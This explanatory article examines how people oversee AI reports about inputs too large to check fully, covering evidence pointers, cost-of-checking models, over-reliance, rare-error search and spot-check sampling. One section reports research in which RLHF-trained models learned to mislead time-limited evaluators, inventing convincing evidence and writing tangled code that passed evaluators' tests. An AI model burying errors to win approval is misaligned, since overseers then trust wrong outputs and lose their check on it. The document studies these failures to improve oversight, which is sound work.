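# Overseeing AI claims about inputs that are costly for people to inspect

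## What makes a claim about an input expensive to check

People now give AI systems more material than anyone has time to go through, such as a day of camera footage, an archive of satellite images, a company's records or a large codebase, and get back a short report. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the report. Checking it by going through the material oneself takes about as much work as the model was supposed to save.

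Suppose a camera films a warehouse loading floor for ten hours, a model processes the recording, and the safety manager receives one sentence: "no forklift came within a metre of a person." That sentence is the *claim*, and the recording is the *input*, the material the claim is about. The manager is the *overseer*, the person who must accept or reject the claim, called a judge in debate experiments and a reviewer by software teams. The manager can read the claim in a few seconds, but the recording runs to 900,000 frames at 25 frames a second, and a forklift passing too close to somebody might appear in only fifty of them.

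### Size, skill and access

The manager's first problem is that there is too much footage, though none of it is hard to watch. Text can pose the same problem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the company broke each law on a list. An expert could check the answers by reading the records, but that would take a lot of time for a single training example.

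Checking a claim can take skill, even when the input is small. A flat image does not show distance directly. A worker standing well behind a forklift can look as if they are touching it, and reliably judging "within a metre" takes some knowledge of the lens, the camera's height and the layout of the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses two tasks that separate skill from size fairly well. One has exam questions that often call for specialised knowledge most people lack. In the other, people have five minutes to answer questions about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, though any fluent adult could answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading.

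Limited access also makes claims hard to check. The manager cannot go back to Tuesday afternoon to measure the warehouse. If a rack hides half an aisle, even a trained analyst with unlimited hours cannot see that half in the recording. Someone checking a satellite image cannot stand in the field on the day the satellite passed over, and a code reviewer may have no way into the live system where a fault would show up. A claim can therefore be right about the footage but wrong about the warehouse, which is what the manager cares about.

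The checking itself also takes several kinds of work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, breaks down the verification of a scientific paper into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering assumptions the author never wrote down, and testing whether the evidence supports the claim. Every verifier has to repeat this work. If an insurer and a union representative also want to know about the forklifts, each faces the same ten hours, so any work the model does once to lay out its evidence saves time for everyone who checks later.

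### Existence, absence and aggregate claims

How much of the input a checker has to inspect depends heavily on the form of the claim. An *existence claim* is a claim that something occurs in the input, and an *absence claim* is a claim that something occurs nowhere in it. An *aggregate claim* is about a total, a share or the overall sense of the input, so it depends on many parts at once.

| Input | Existence claim | Absence claim | Aggregate claim |
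|---|---|---|---|
| Video | A forklift passed within a metre of a person | No forklift came within a metre of a person | Forklifts were moving for most of the shift |
| Documents | One supplier contract has a penalty for late payment | No contract in the file lets the buyer cancel early | Most of the complaints concern late delivery |
| Satellite images | A new road crosses the reserve | No building went up in the reserve last year | Tree cover fell by a tenth |
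| Code | One function writes passwords to a log file | No user input reaches the database unfiltered | A third of the functions have no tests |

A single output can mix these forms. In the company-records example, a "yes" for some law is an existence claim, which the model could support by citing the page that records the violation, while a "no" is an absence claim about the whole file.

A claim that something exists in the input can come with a short proof. Had the model reported a close pass, it could have added "14:07:31 to 14:07:36", and the manager would have needed to watch only those five seconds. Such a reference is an *evidence pointer*, meaning a quotation, page, timestamp, image region, or file and line that supposedly supports the claim. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker for the work of AI agents around this idea.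 Each claim comes with a locator, and a separate component retrieves the source at that location and compares it with the claim. It rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve. The rest of the input can stay unread. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, make the logic explicit for records of automated actions: one valid record is enough to show that the required evidence exists, even if the status of other candidate records remains unclear.

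A pointer to the relevant clip mostly removes the work of searching through a large input. The manager still has to judge whether the gap in the clip is less than a metre, and may not be able to tell if the clip was filmed from a bad angle.

An absence claim can't be checked at a single place in the input. No one timestamp, for example, can show that nothing happened all day. The model can report that it found nothing, but the value of that report depends on where it looked. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. Finding nothing justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence completely covers its own scope, S(E), and that scope contains the scope of the question, S(q), so that S(q) ⊆ S(E). Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

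One example is the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. A person checking the answer has a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the top twenty results of a keyword search, the question remains open. It also remains open if the same list is a complete index of the main track, because a paper in another track could have the phrase in its title. If the list is a complete index of the conference, the answer is no.

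A model reviewing warehouse footage can fall short in two ways. If it examines only one frame a second, it can miss what happens between those frames. If it examines every frame but the camera can't see one of the aisles, its review covers less of the warehouse than the manager asked about. The manager also has to rely on the model or its logs to learn which frames it examined, which adds another claim to check.

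To conclude that a record is "not in the records" rather than "not found in this search", a verifier needs reason to think the search covered every record that could have counted. Wu and colleagues add that even if it did, a record missing today may have arrived on time and disappeared later, if the system keeps records only for a limited period.

A claim that something is absent from an input can be easier to check if the input has a suitable structure, such as a sorted order. The internet's Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, receives many queries for names that do not exist, and it needs a way to answer them that cannot be forged. Gieben and Mekking (2014), in *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS*, explain the method with a zone of three names: example.org, a.example.org and d.example.org. The operator sorts the names and signs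 a record for each gap between neighbours. When someone asks for b.example.org, the server returns the signed record showing that the next name after "a" is "d". Since "b" would come between them, it does not exist. The proof stays about this short however many names the zone contains.

This works because sorting fixes where the missing item would have to be, and because a trusted party has gone through the whole list and signed the gaps between entries. Raw footage has neither property, so a close pass could occur at any second. The warehouse could put a position tag on every worker and forklift and have a computer log the distances between them, smallest first. If the top entry read 1.4 metres, the manager could accept the claim at a glance, provided that the tags were accurate and no visitor had walked in without one. The work would then lie in building the index and making sure it was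 complete.

A finite list of separate requirements is a weaker kind of structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of an organiser checking whether a schedule has no conflicts. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room may overlap. The organiser lists the individual requirements before consulting the model, so the model's answers cannot change the list, and then picks requirements at random to test. Each test is easy, but if only one of N requirements fails, a random test misses it with probability 1 − 1/N, so each pass is weak evidence when the list is long.

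One counterexample is enough to refute a false claim that something is absent, so anyone who has found the bad five seconds can show them to the manager. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, tries to make use of this.

Aggregate claims also lack a single decisive passage, but they can tolerate some errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers feeding into it are wrong. If forklifts were moving for 80% of the shift, misjudging a few minutes does not change the conclusion that they were moving for most of it. This robustness makes it possible to use a *spot-check*, the full inspection of a small part of the input or of a small share of the claims. Guan and colleagues explain why. If the output stays correct when up to a fraction ε of the underlying answers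 are wrong, then a wrong output means that more than a fraction ε of them are wrong. A random sample whose size grows with 1/ε will probably include one of these errors. The required sample size does not depend on the length of the input.

This reasoning fails when the output depends on every answer, and the verifier then has to check each one. The forklift claim is an example, since one bad second in 36,000 makes it false. Aggregate claims can be fragile too. A small error could change whether "most of the shift" is judged true if the real figure is 50.5%, but not if it is 80%, and an overseer who has not seen the footage may not know which case applies.

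### Too long to check, or beyond understanding

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays reliable as the systems reach and pass human ability. The overseer typically lacks the time or knowledge to match the system, but must still draw sound conclusions from its output when it may not be trustworthy.

That definition, which follows Bowman and colleagues, doesn't specify what the overseer lacks. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Buck Shlegeris, AI Alignment Forum, 2024) argues that researchers focus too much on very powerful systems whose actions have properties no human could understand. Shlegeris considers it more central that AI systems take too many actions for people to investigate them all, even though people could eventually understand any one of them. Oversight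 techniques are then useful because they improve the quality of oversight per hour of human time.

A developer that must oversee many actions will spend far less human labour on each one than the whole project's budget would allow. Shlegeris finds it implausible that early transformative models, not much smarter than people, could take a dangerous action that would escape notice even if the entire budget went into examining it. It is much more plausible that such an action would escape notice in the few minutes of review it actually gets. Shlegeris grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions, the distinction between too expensive to check and impossible to check disappears. The argument is therefore strongest for models near human level and weakens as models move further beyond it.

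Checking the warehouse claim is plainly a problem of quantity, since a patient person with a calibrated image could settle it. Shlegeris also distinguishes low throughput from high latency. Throughput is too low if the manager can check only one of the six shifts the warehouse runs each week. Latency is too high if the result for Monday's shift arrives after Tuesday's has started.

In the comments under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, one reader asked what it could mean to understand a single action, such as a maze-solving system's left turn, apart from the whole route. A reply gave an example from software, in which an AI system fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the change, and a reviewer must rate it and decide whether it introduces a vulnerability. The reviewer needs some understanding of the surrounding code, the tests and the purpose of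 the change. The first reader suggested talking about subproblems and their solutions instead of understanding actions. The exchange clarified that the overseer needs to know enough to tell how good the given answer is, even without knowing the best one, just as the manager has to be able to grade the forklift report without being able to write it.

Another commenter took up Shlegeris's question of how many labels powerful models will need. If larger models learn more from each label, developers can use fewer labels and spend much more on each. The commenter cited a paper that found larger reinforcement-learning models were more sample-efficient, although its set-up involved several agents.

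The most substantial reply endorsed the quantitative picture and linked to theoretical work on it, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024). The paper treats human judgment as a query that anyone can make but that takes resources, and aims to reach the right verdict with few queries. Its motivating example is Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York statutes in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them did not know how much. It seems that expert lawyers would have to read all of a statute written by a language model before trusting it, because they would want to establish an absence claim, that no such phrases appear anywhere in the text.

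Brown-Cohen then adds questions that the AI system can answer but whose answers people cannot judge. The theoretical model assumes that each such answer breaks down into a longer series of steps that people can judge one at a time. Under that assumption, the problem is again "too long" rather than "beyond understanding", though perhaps so long that not even the AI system could write the steps out. For example, an AI system might have learned a quick and accurate rule of thumb from its entire training data, with no justification much shorter than the data. For an overseer with a fixed budget, such an answer is hardly better than a claim nobody could understand.

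A fixed budget allows only partial checking, which an error can survive in two ways. The overseer may never open the part of the input that contains the error, or may look at the error and not notice it. The *detection rate* is the probability that a reviewer notices an error that is present in what they inspect. An error that remains in the work after checking is an *escaped error*. Escaped errors are hard to count because the check that missed them leaves no record of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of AI-written code that goes through human review does not show how deeply anyone reviewed it or how many defects escaped. Likewise, a year of approved warehouse reports would not show whether there were close passes that nobody saw.

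## How errors get through as checking costs more

The safety manager will not watch ten hours of footage, but might spend fifteen minutes checking the forklift report. Whether that is a sensible amount of time depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm a missed one would do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes both in a small model of checking. The core of the model comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

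### How long it pays to check

Suppose a report contains a serious error with probability q, and an overseer checks it for V minutes. If the error is there, the probability of having found it by then is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. The formula assumes that the checker searches steadily and has no idea where the error might be. With κ = 5, the checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Missed errors include both those in parts the checker didn't read and those the checker read but didn't notice.

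An error that the overseer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, when somebody has to trace it and undo the damage, and c is larger than R. The expected total is

V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

Each minute of checking costs a minute. At first it saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average, which is the chance that it turns up an error times the saving from repairing the error now instead of later. The saving shrinks as checking goes on, because most of the errors that are there have already come to light. The overseer should stop once another minute saves less than a minute, which happens at

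V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

V* is the best checking time and q† is a break-even error rate. If the model errs less often than q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, and the overseer should accept the report without checking it. If the model errs more often, the overseer should check just long enough to lower the share of reports that go out wrong to q†.

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. q† is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model gets one report in ten wrong, the overseer should check each report for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors.

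If the input is harder and the same errors take twice as long to find (κ = 10), q† doubles to 1.7%. The best checking time rises to about 18 minutes, but twice as many wrong reports still get through. The table continues the calculation for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Average time to find an error (κ) | Break-even error rate (q†) | Best checking time (V*) | Errors caught | Reports that go out wrong |
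|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 0.85% | 12 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 10 min | 1.7% | 18 min | 83% | 1.7% |
| 20 min | 3.4% | 22 min | 66% | 3.4% |
| 40 min | 6.8% | 16 min | 32% | 6.8% |
| 60 min | 10.2% | 0 min | 0% | 10% |

As checking gets slower, the time an overseer should spend on it rises at first, peaks at about 22 minutes and then falls to zero. For the overseer at the bottom of the table, checking nothing is the correct choice. The warehouse recording is well past the point where checking stops being worthwhile. Someone watching it at normal speed needs five hours on average to reach a given moment, so if missing a close pass is only as bad as losing ten hours, no amount of watching is worth the time. An injury is far worse than that, so it gives the manager reason to watch or to look for a faster way of checking.

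In this model, the share of reports that go out wrong is q† whenever the AI model's own error rate is above q†. With κ = 5, if a better AI model cuts errors from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to less than one, but 0.85% of reports still go out wrong. Lijo concludes that over this range better AI models save time but don't improve quality. Quality improves if errors become easier to find, easier to repair, or if missing them has worse consequences. Evidence pointers, debate and dividing an input into parts are all attempts to lower κ.

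The calculation assumes that the overseer counts the whole of c, although it often falls on someone else. If the manager counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, the break-even rate rises from 0.85% to 10%, and checking a model that is wrong one time in ten no longer seems worthwhile.

### Trusting the model too much

Overseers seldom know the true error rate, q. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of reports and the overseer believes it is wrong in 1%. With κ = 5, this overseer checks for 50 seconds, while one who knew the true rate would check for 12 minutes. The shorter check catches only 15% of the errors, so 8.5% of reports go out wrong, ten times as many as with the longer check.

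The trusting overseer spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each report, but once the time later lost to missed errors is counted, each report takes 33.5 minutes more than it should. In general, believing the error rate to be m times lower than it is wastes κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per report, provided that both overseers check at least a little. Someone who instead believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only seven minutes a report. But the time saved by trusting too much shows up the same day, while the errors turn up later and perhaps in another department, so a firm that measures only speed will prefer the trusting overseer.

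The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but the direction of the result holds for a curve of any shape. Somebody who thinks errors are rarer expects each minute of checking to find fewer of them, so their best checking time can only fall or stay the same, and less checking cannot find more errors. Lijo's proof depends on some other assumptions: a report has at most one error that matters, repairs work, the overseer minimises expected total time, and the overseer fixes the checking time in advance. If the overseer instead stops at the first error found, the share of reports that go out wrong is no longer constant. It falls from 0.84% when the AI errs 2% of the time to 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time, so slightly more wrong reports get through when the AI is more accurate. The analysis also leaves out false alarms.

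Lijo then tested some of this on AI reviewers. Each checked a brief giving nine figures for three companies, taken from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected. A brief was either correct or contained one error Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups.

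The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, on 25 faulty briefs at each limit. The first lookup helped most, as the theory predicts. However, the fitted exponential curve matches the results only roughly. It predicts that three lookups catch 62% of errors rather than 48%, and it fits only slightly better than a straight line.

In a second experiment, the reviewer chose how much to check. The prompt set the time for a lookup at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The theory predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It appears to have compared the time a full check would take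 with the time it could expect to lose by not checking, and chosen whichever was less.

Lijo then told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews the reviewer looked up nothing, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. Under the time values in the prompt, trusting the drafter saved 21 minutes a brief but lost 135. The stated 3% was below the 4.5% threshold for checking, so skipping the check would have been the right decision if that rate had been true. In another version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

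All 16 errors that got through in these trials did so because the reviewer never opened a line that would have exposed them. Whenever it opened such a line, it corrected the figure. In this task a wrong number is obvious beside the right one, so the result may not carry over to judging distances in a video. The trials also involved no people and tested only one model, whose instructions stated its costs. The errors were planted, and may be easier to catch than natural ones.

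### Whether people weigh the cost of verifying

The closest human evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI output when it is wrong.

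Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in those experiments saved people too little work. If checking an explanation of a passage takes about as long as reading the passage, a person who wants to avoid the effort will skip both. Mazes let the researchers vary the effort of doing the task separately from the effort of checking the explanation, by making the maze bigger or the explanation harder to follow.

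When the AI only suggested an exit, people over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no detectable difference in the easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would help in the medium ones too.

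The same route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") took much more work to follow. People who got the list over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who got no explanation at all. Turning the route blue after it crossed a wall made errors easier to spot, and over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent.

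So people responded to how much effort checking took and to the reward for being right, roughly as the effort model predicts. But in this study, the explanation for every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw, which anyone who followed the route would find. Real explanations may not reveal errors this way. For example, a model's account of ten hours of video can be easy to follow and show no sign of what it left out.

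### Rare errors

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this for visual search in 2005, and many experiments have since repeated the finding. In these experiments, people typically look through a series of images for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in a scanned bag. They miss perhaps 10% of targets when half the images contain one, but can miss 30 or 40% when few images do, even though the targets are no harder to see.

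Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They tested whether people searching for rare targets lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a target from everything else, or shift their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before they say a target is there. The criterion shifted strongly towards "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, and sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

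Some of this could be sensible behaviour. In Lijo's model, an overseer with κ = 5 who knows the error rate catches 92% of errors when 10% of reports contain an error, 58% when 2% do and 15% when 1% do. When errors are rarer, each report is less likely to be wrong, so the overseer gives it less attention and misses a larger share of the errors. That is efficient if c has the right value. But people who set up searches for rare things often consider a miss far more serious than the searcher's habits imply. In North America, breast screening finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

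Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. Someone who is told dozens of times in a row that they were right to report nothing learns to expect nothing. People who review AI reports rarely find out right away that a report they approved was wrong, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. None of these experiments involved checking AI reports for errors.

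There are few good remedies for missing rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback helped them find more rare targets, and these also produced more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread known targets with feedback through the search, and people missed fewer of the rare ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind had been planted. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets had drawn people's eyes towards similar features, without leading them to inspect more items. A company that plants mistakes in AI reports to keep its reviewers alert should therefore expect them to get better mostly at finding mistakes like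 the planted ones.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, minutes at the screen are a poor measure of V, because a person can watch an hour of empty warehouse floor while thinking about something else.

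### Short time limits on long texts

Somebody else often decides how long a reviewer gets. Naito (2026) explains in *Flow-by-Flow* that if the number of items an institution such as a patent office must review, times the time each one needs, exceeds its reviewers' total time, some items go unread or all of them are read less thoroughly. Naito's argument is theoretical, but Naito cites evidence that patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and that they then search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity.

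An overloaded office may not notice that its detection rate has fallen. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports, 5% of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They find 40 and miss 10. If the number of reports doubles, the error rate stays the same and the detection rate halves, they still find 40 but miss 60.

Bowman and colleagues used their five-minute reading task to measure how much a chatbot helps people under that kind of pressure. Each multiple-choice question had four options. People working alone got 48.6% right, and the chatbot, a 2022 model, got 66.9% right at its best. People who could question the chatbot got 76.8% right, and a vote among four of them, weighted by their confidence, reached 86.0%. In earlier research, people with no time limit had scored 93.5%.

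Participants said the best methods were to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer, or to search the story for an unusual word the model had mentioned. Both methods replace a five-minute search of the whole story with a quick look at one passage. They worked less well for claims about the story as a whole that required interpretation, such as what its message was. On those claims, the model tended to invent things or make too much of weak hints.

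The result is encouraging but comes from a small experiment. Each figure for people is based on four participants and 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth participant, a very fast reader who scored 89% without help, because the experiment needed people who could not do the task alone. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which overseers in real work usually do not. Even at maximum confidence, the combined vote was wrong 12% of the time.

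In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined the conversation logs from that experiment. They suspected that people had answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would help less as models come to know more than people do. The logs for the exam questions fit that suspicion. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. The timed stories showed no such pattern, possibly because participants had the story in front of them and could check what the model said, but the logs don't show whether this is the reason.

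Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, on medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban, subjects most participants knew little about. In one, 192 people questioned a chatbot that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had copied the chatbot's.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that such answers were usually right. By the end, they had grown more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, in which people count every detail that checks out as support for the conclusion.

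Online sources may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would produce some of the same pattern. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not make them more accurate overall, and experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to help.

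Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%, compared with 73% and 74% for the two groups that saw one. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 others, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. The group is too small to show much, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, twenty minutes of checking did little to improve the accuracy of an answer people had already seen. The later sections of a long report are likewise less likely to correct a reader who has already accepted its summary.

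### Training against a hurried judge

So far, the model's errors have been the same whatever the overseer does, but training can change them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If people approve wrong answers because they miss the errors, training rewards those answers too.

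Suppose a judge has three minutes to check each answer, and a model makes two kinds of error. Obvious errors take one minute to find on average, and buried ones take twenty. By the detection curve, the judge approves 5% of answers with an obvious error and 86% of answers with a buried one. If the model makes both kinds equally often, the judge approves 46% of its wrong answers.

The model can now raise its score by getting more answers right or by replacing obvious errors with buried ones. Burying an error raises the chance that the judge approves the wrong answer from 5% to 86%. Replacing a buried error with a correct answer raises the chance of approval by at most another 14 points. If correct answers are hard to produce, most of the gain in reward comes from burying errors. Once nine in ten errors are buried, the judge accepts 78% of wrong answers, even though the model is wrong as often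 as before and the judge puts in the same effort. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets approved.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about the same collection of long stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues used, and gave an argument for each answer. The other wrote short programs for problems from the APPS coding benchmark. Paid evaluators judged 250 questions from each task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

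After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the rise did not come from less effort.

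The errors were also harder to find after training. The reading model had invented evidence before training too, but that evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its invented evidence looked convincing, and its arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. It also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, so looking up the passage did not necessarily help. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code ran a few tests of their own instead, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

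Only part of this came from judges who were in a hurry. The reward in the coding task was a fair imitation of a quick check. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a handful of simple tests, and the researchers then rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. But one version of the reading model learned from ratings by people who had no time limit, and its false acceptance still rose by those 24.1 points. Another version learned from ratings by users of a public chatbot site, and its false acceptance rose almost as much, from 46.7% to 70.2%. A model that predicts ratings makes its own mistakes, and training can exploit those as well as the raters' mistakes. The study also kept the evaluators' time limits fixed, so it cannot show how much of the harm more time would undo.

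Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled the evaluators far less often. This training required an answer key for the reading questions and an average of 34 tests for each program, but a new ten-hour recording of a warehouse has no answer key.

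## Spot-checking: what a sample can and cannot show

Nobody has an answer key for the warehouse recording, but the safety manager can write a small part of one by watching some randomly chosen minutes and noting what happened in each. If any of those minutes shows a forklift within a metre of a person, the model's report is wrong. If none does, the manager still has some evidence about the minutes nobody watched, and can calculate how strong it is.

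### The chance of missing every error

Cut the ten hours into N = 600 one-minute segments, and suppose that k of them are bad, meaning that they show a close pass. The manager picks n segments at random and watches each from start to finish. There are C(N, n) ways to pick n segments out of N, all equally likely, and C(N − k, n) of them include no bad segment. The probability of missing every bad segment is therefore

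P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

A simpler formula comes close. The first bad segment lies outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, it takes up one of the places outside, so the next bad segment is slightly less likely to be outside as well, and so on. This gives an upper limit:

P(miss) ≤ (1 − n/N)^k

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses this limit to audit document searches, but it applies equally to video. The table gives the exact number of minutes the manager must watch for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad segment.

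| Bad segments | Share of the recording | Views needed if the manager notices every close pass | Views needed if the manager notices 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 56 | 81 |
| 6 | 1% | 235 | 337 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 570 | impossible |

If 30 segments are bad, sampling for less than an hour gives a reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one. If six are bad, the same chance takes almost four hours. If only one is bad, it takes nine and a half hours, half an hour less than watching everything.

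In the last column, the manager's detection rate is 70%. The chance of finding a single bad segment is then 0.7 × n/600, which is only 70% even if the manager watches all ten hours. With k bad segments, the manager has more chances to notice one, and the limit on the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − 0.7n/N)^k. This formula assumes that missing one bad segment doesn't make the manager more likely to miss another. If all 30 close passes happen at the far end of an aisle, where the manager cannot judge distances, a manager who misses one will probably miss the rest, and 81 views will not be enough.

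A manager with a fixed amount of time could also watch fewer segments and view each one twice. Suppose a second viewing catches 70% of what the first one missed, which raises the detection rate to 91%. Watching 300 segments once gives a 35% chance of finding a single close pass, while watching 150 of them twice gives only 23%. Until the manager has watched every segment once, watching a new one is more likely to reveal the close pass than rewatching an old one.

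A longer recording doesn't always need a much larger sample. If 5% of the minutes are bad, the manager needs 56 views for a ten-hour recording and 59 for a hundred-hour one. But if the hundred hours contain only six bad minutes, the manager needs about 2,360 views, ten times as many as a ten-hour recording with six bad minutes would need. The required sample depends on how common the bad minutes are, which the manager usually doesn't know.

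### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the manager watches 60 random minutes and sees no close pass. If a share p of all the minutes contained one, the chance of seeing none would be about (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So the manager can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one minute in twenty contains a close pass. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3/n after n checks without an error. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

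For a recording of exactly 600 minutes, 60 clean views rule out 28 or more bad minutes, but not 27. In a very large input, the manager would need 299 clean checks to lower the limit on the bad share to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%. If the manager catches only 70% of the problems in the sample, the limit after n clean views is 3/(0.7n), or about 7% for 60 views.

The 95% means that a recording with more than about 5% bad minutes would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It isn't the chance that this particular recording is nearly free of close passes, which also depends on what the manager already knew about the warehouse, such as whether forklifts and people use separate aisles.

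Sampling works much better for aggregate claims. If the model's claim is that forklifts were moving for most of the shift, the manager can look at 100 random moments and count. If a forklift is moving in 80 of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, and the true share very probably lies between 72% and 88%. If the true share were 50.5%, though, the manager would need roughly 38,000 moments to reduce the margin of error to half a point.

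### Clustered errors and predictable checks

The sampling formula does not depend on where the bad segments are, as long as the manager picks each minute separately. Suppose all 30 fall in one half-hour, when a temporary driver was on duty. Sixty separately chosen minutes will still include at least one of them 96% of the time. Picking one of the ten hours at random and watching it through would be more convenient, but if the half-hour falls within a single hour, the manager has only a 10% chance of picking that hour. A lawyer who samples whole files takes the same risk if the model has misread every contract with one supplier and those contracts are all in one file.

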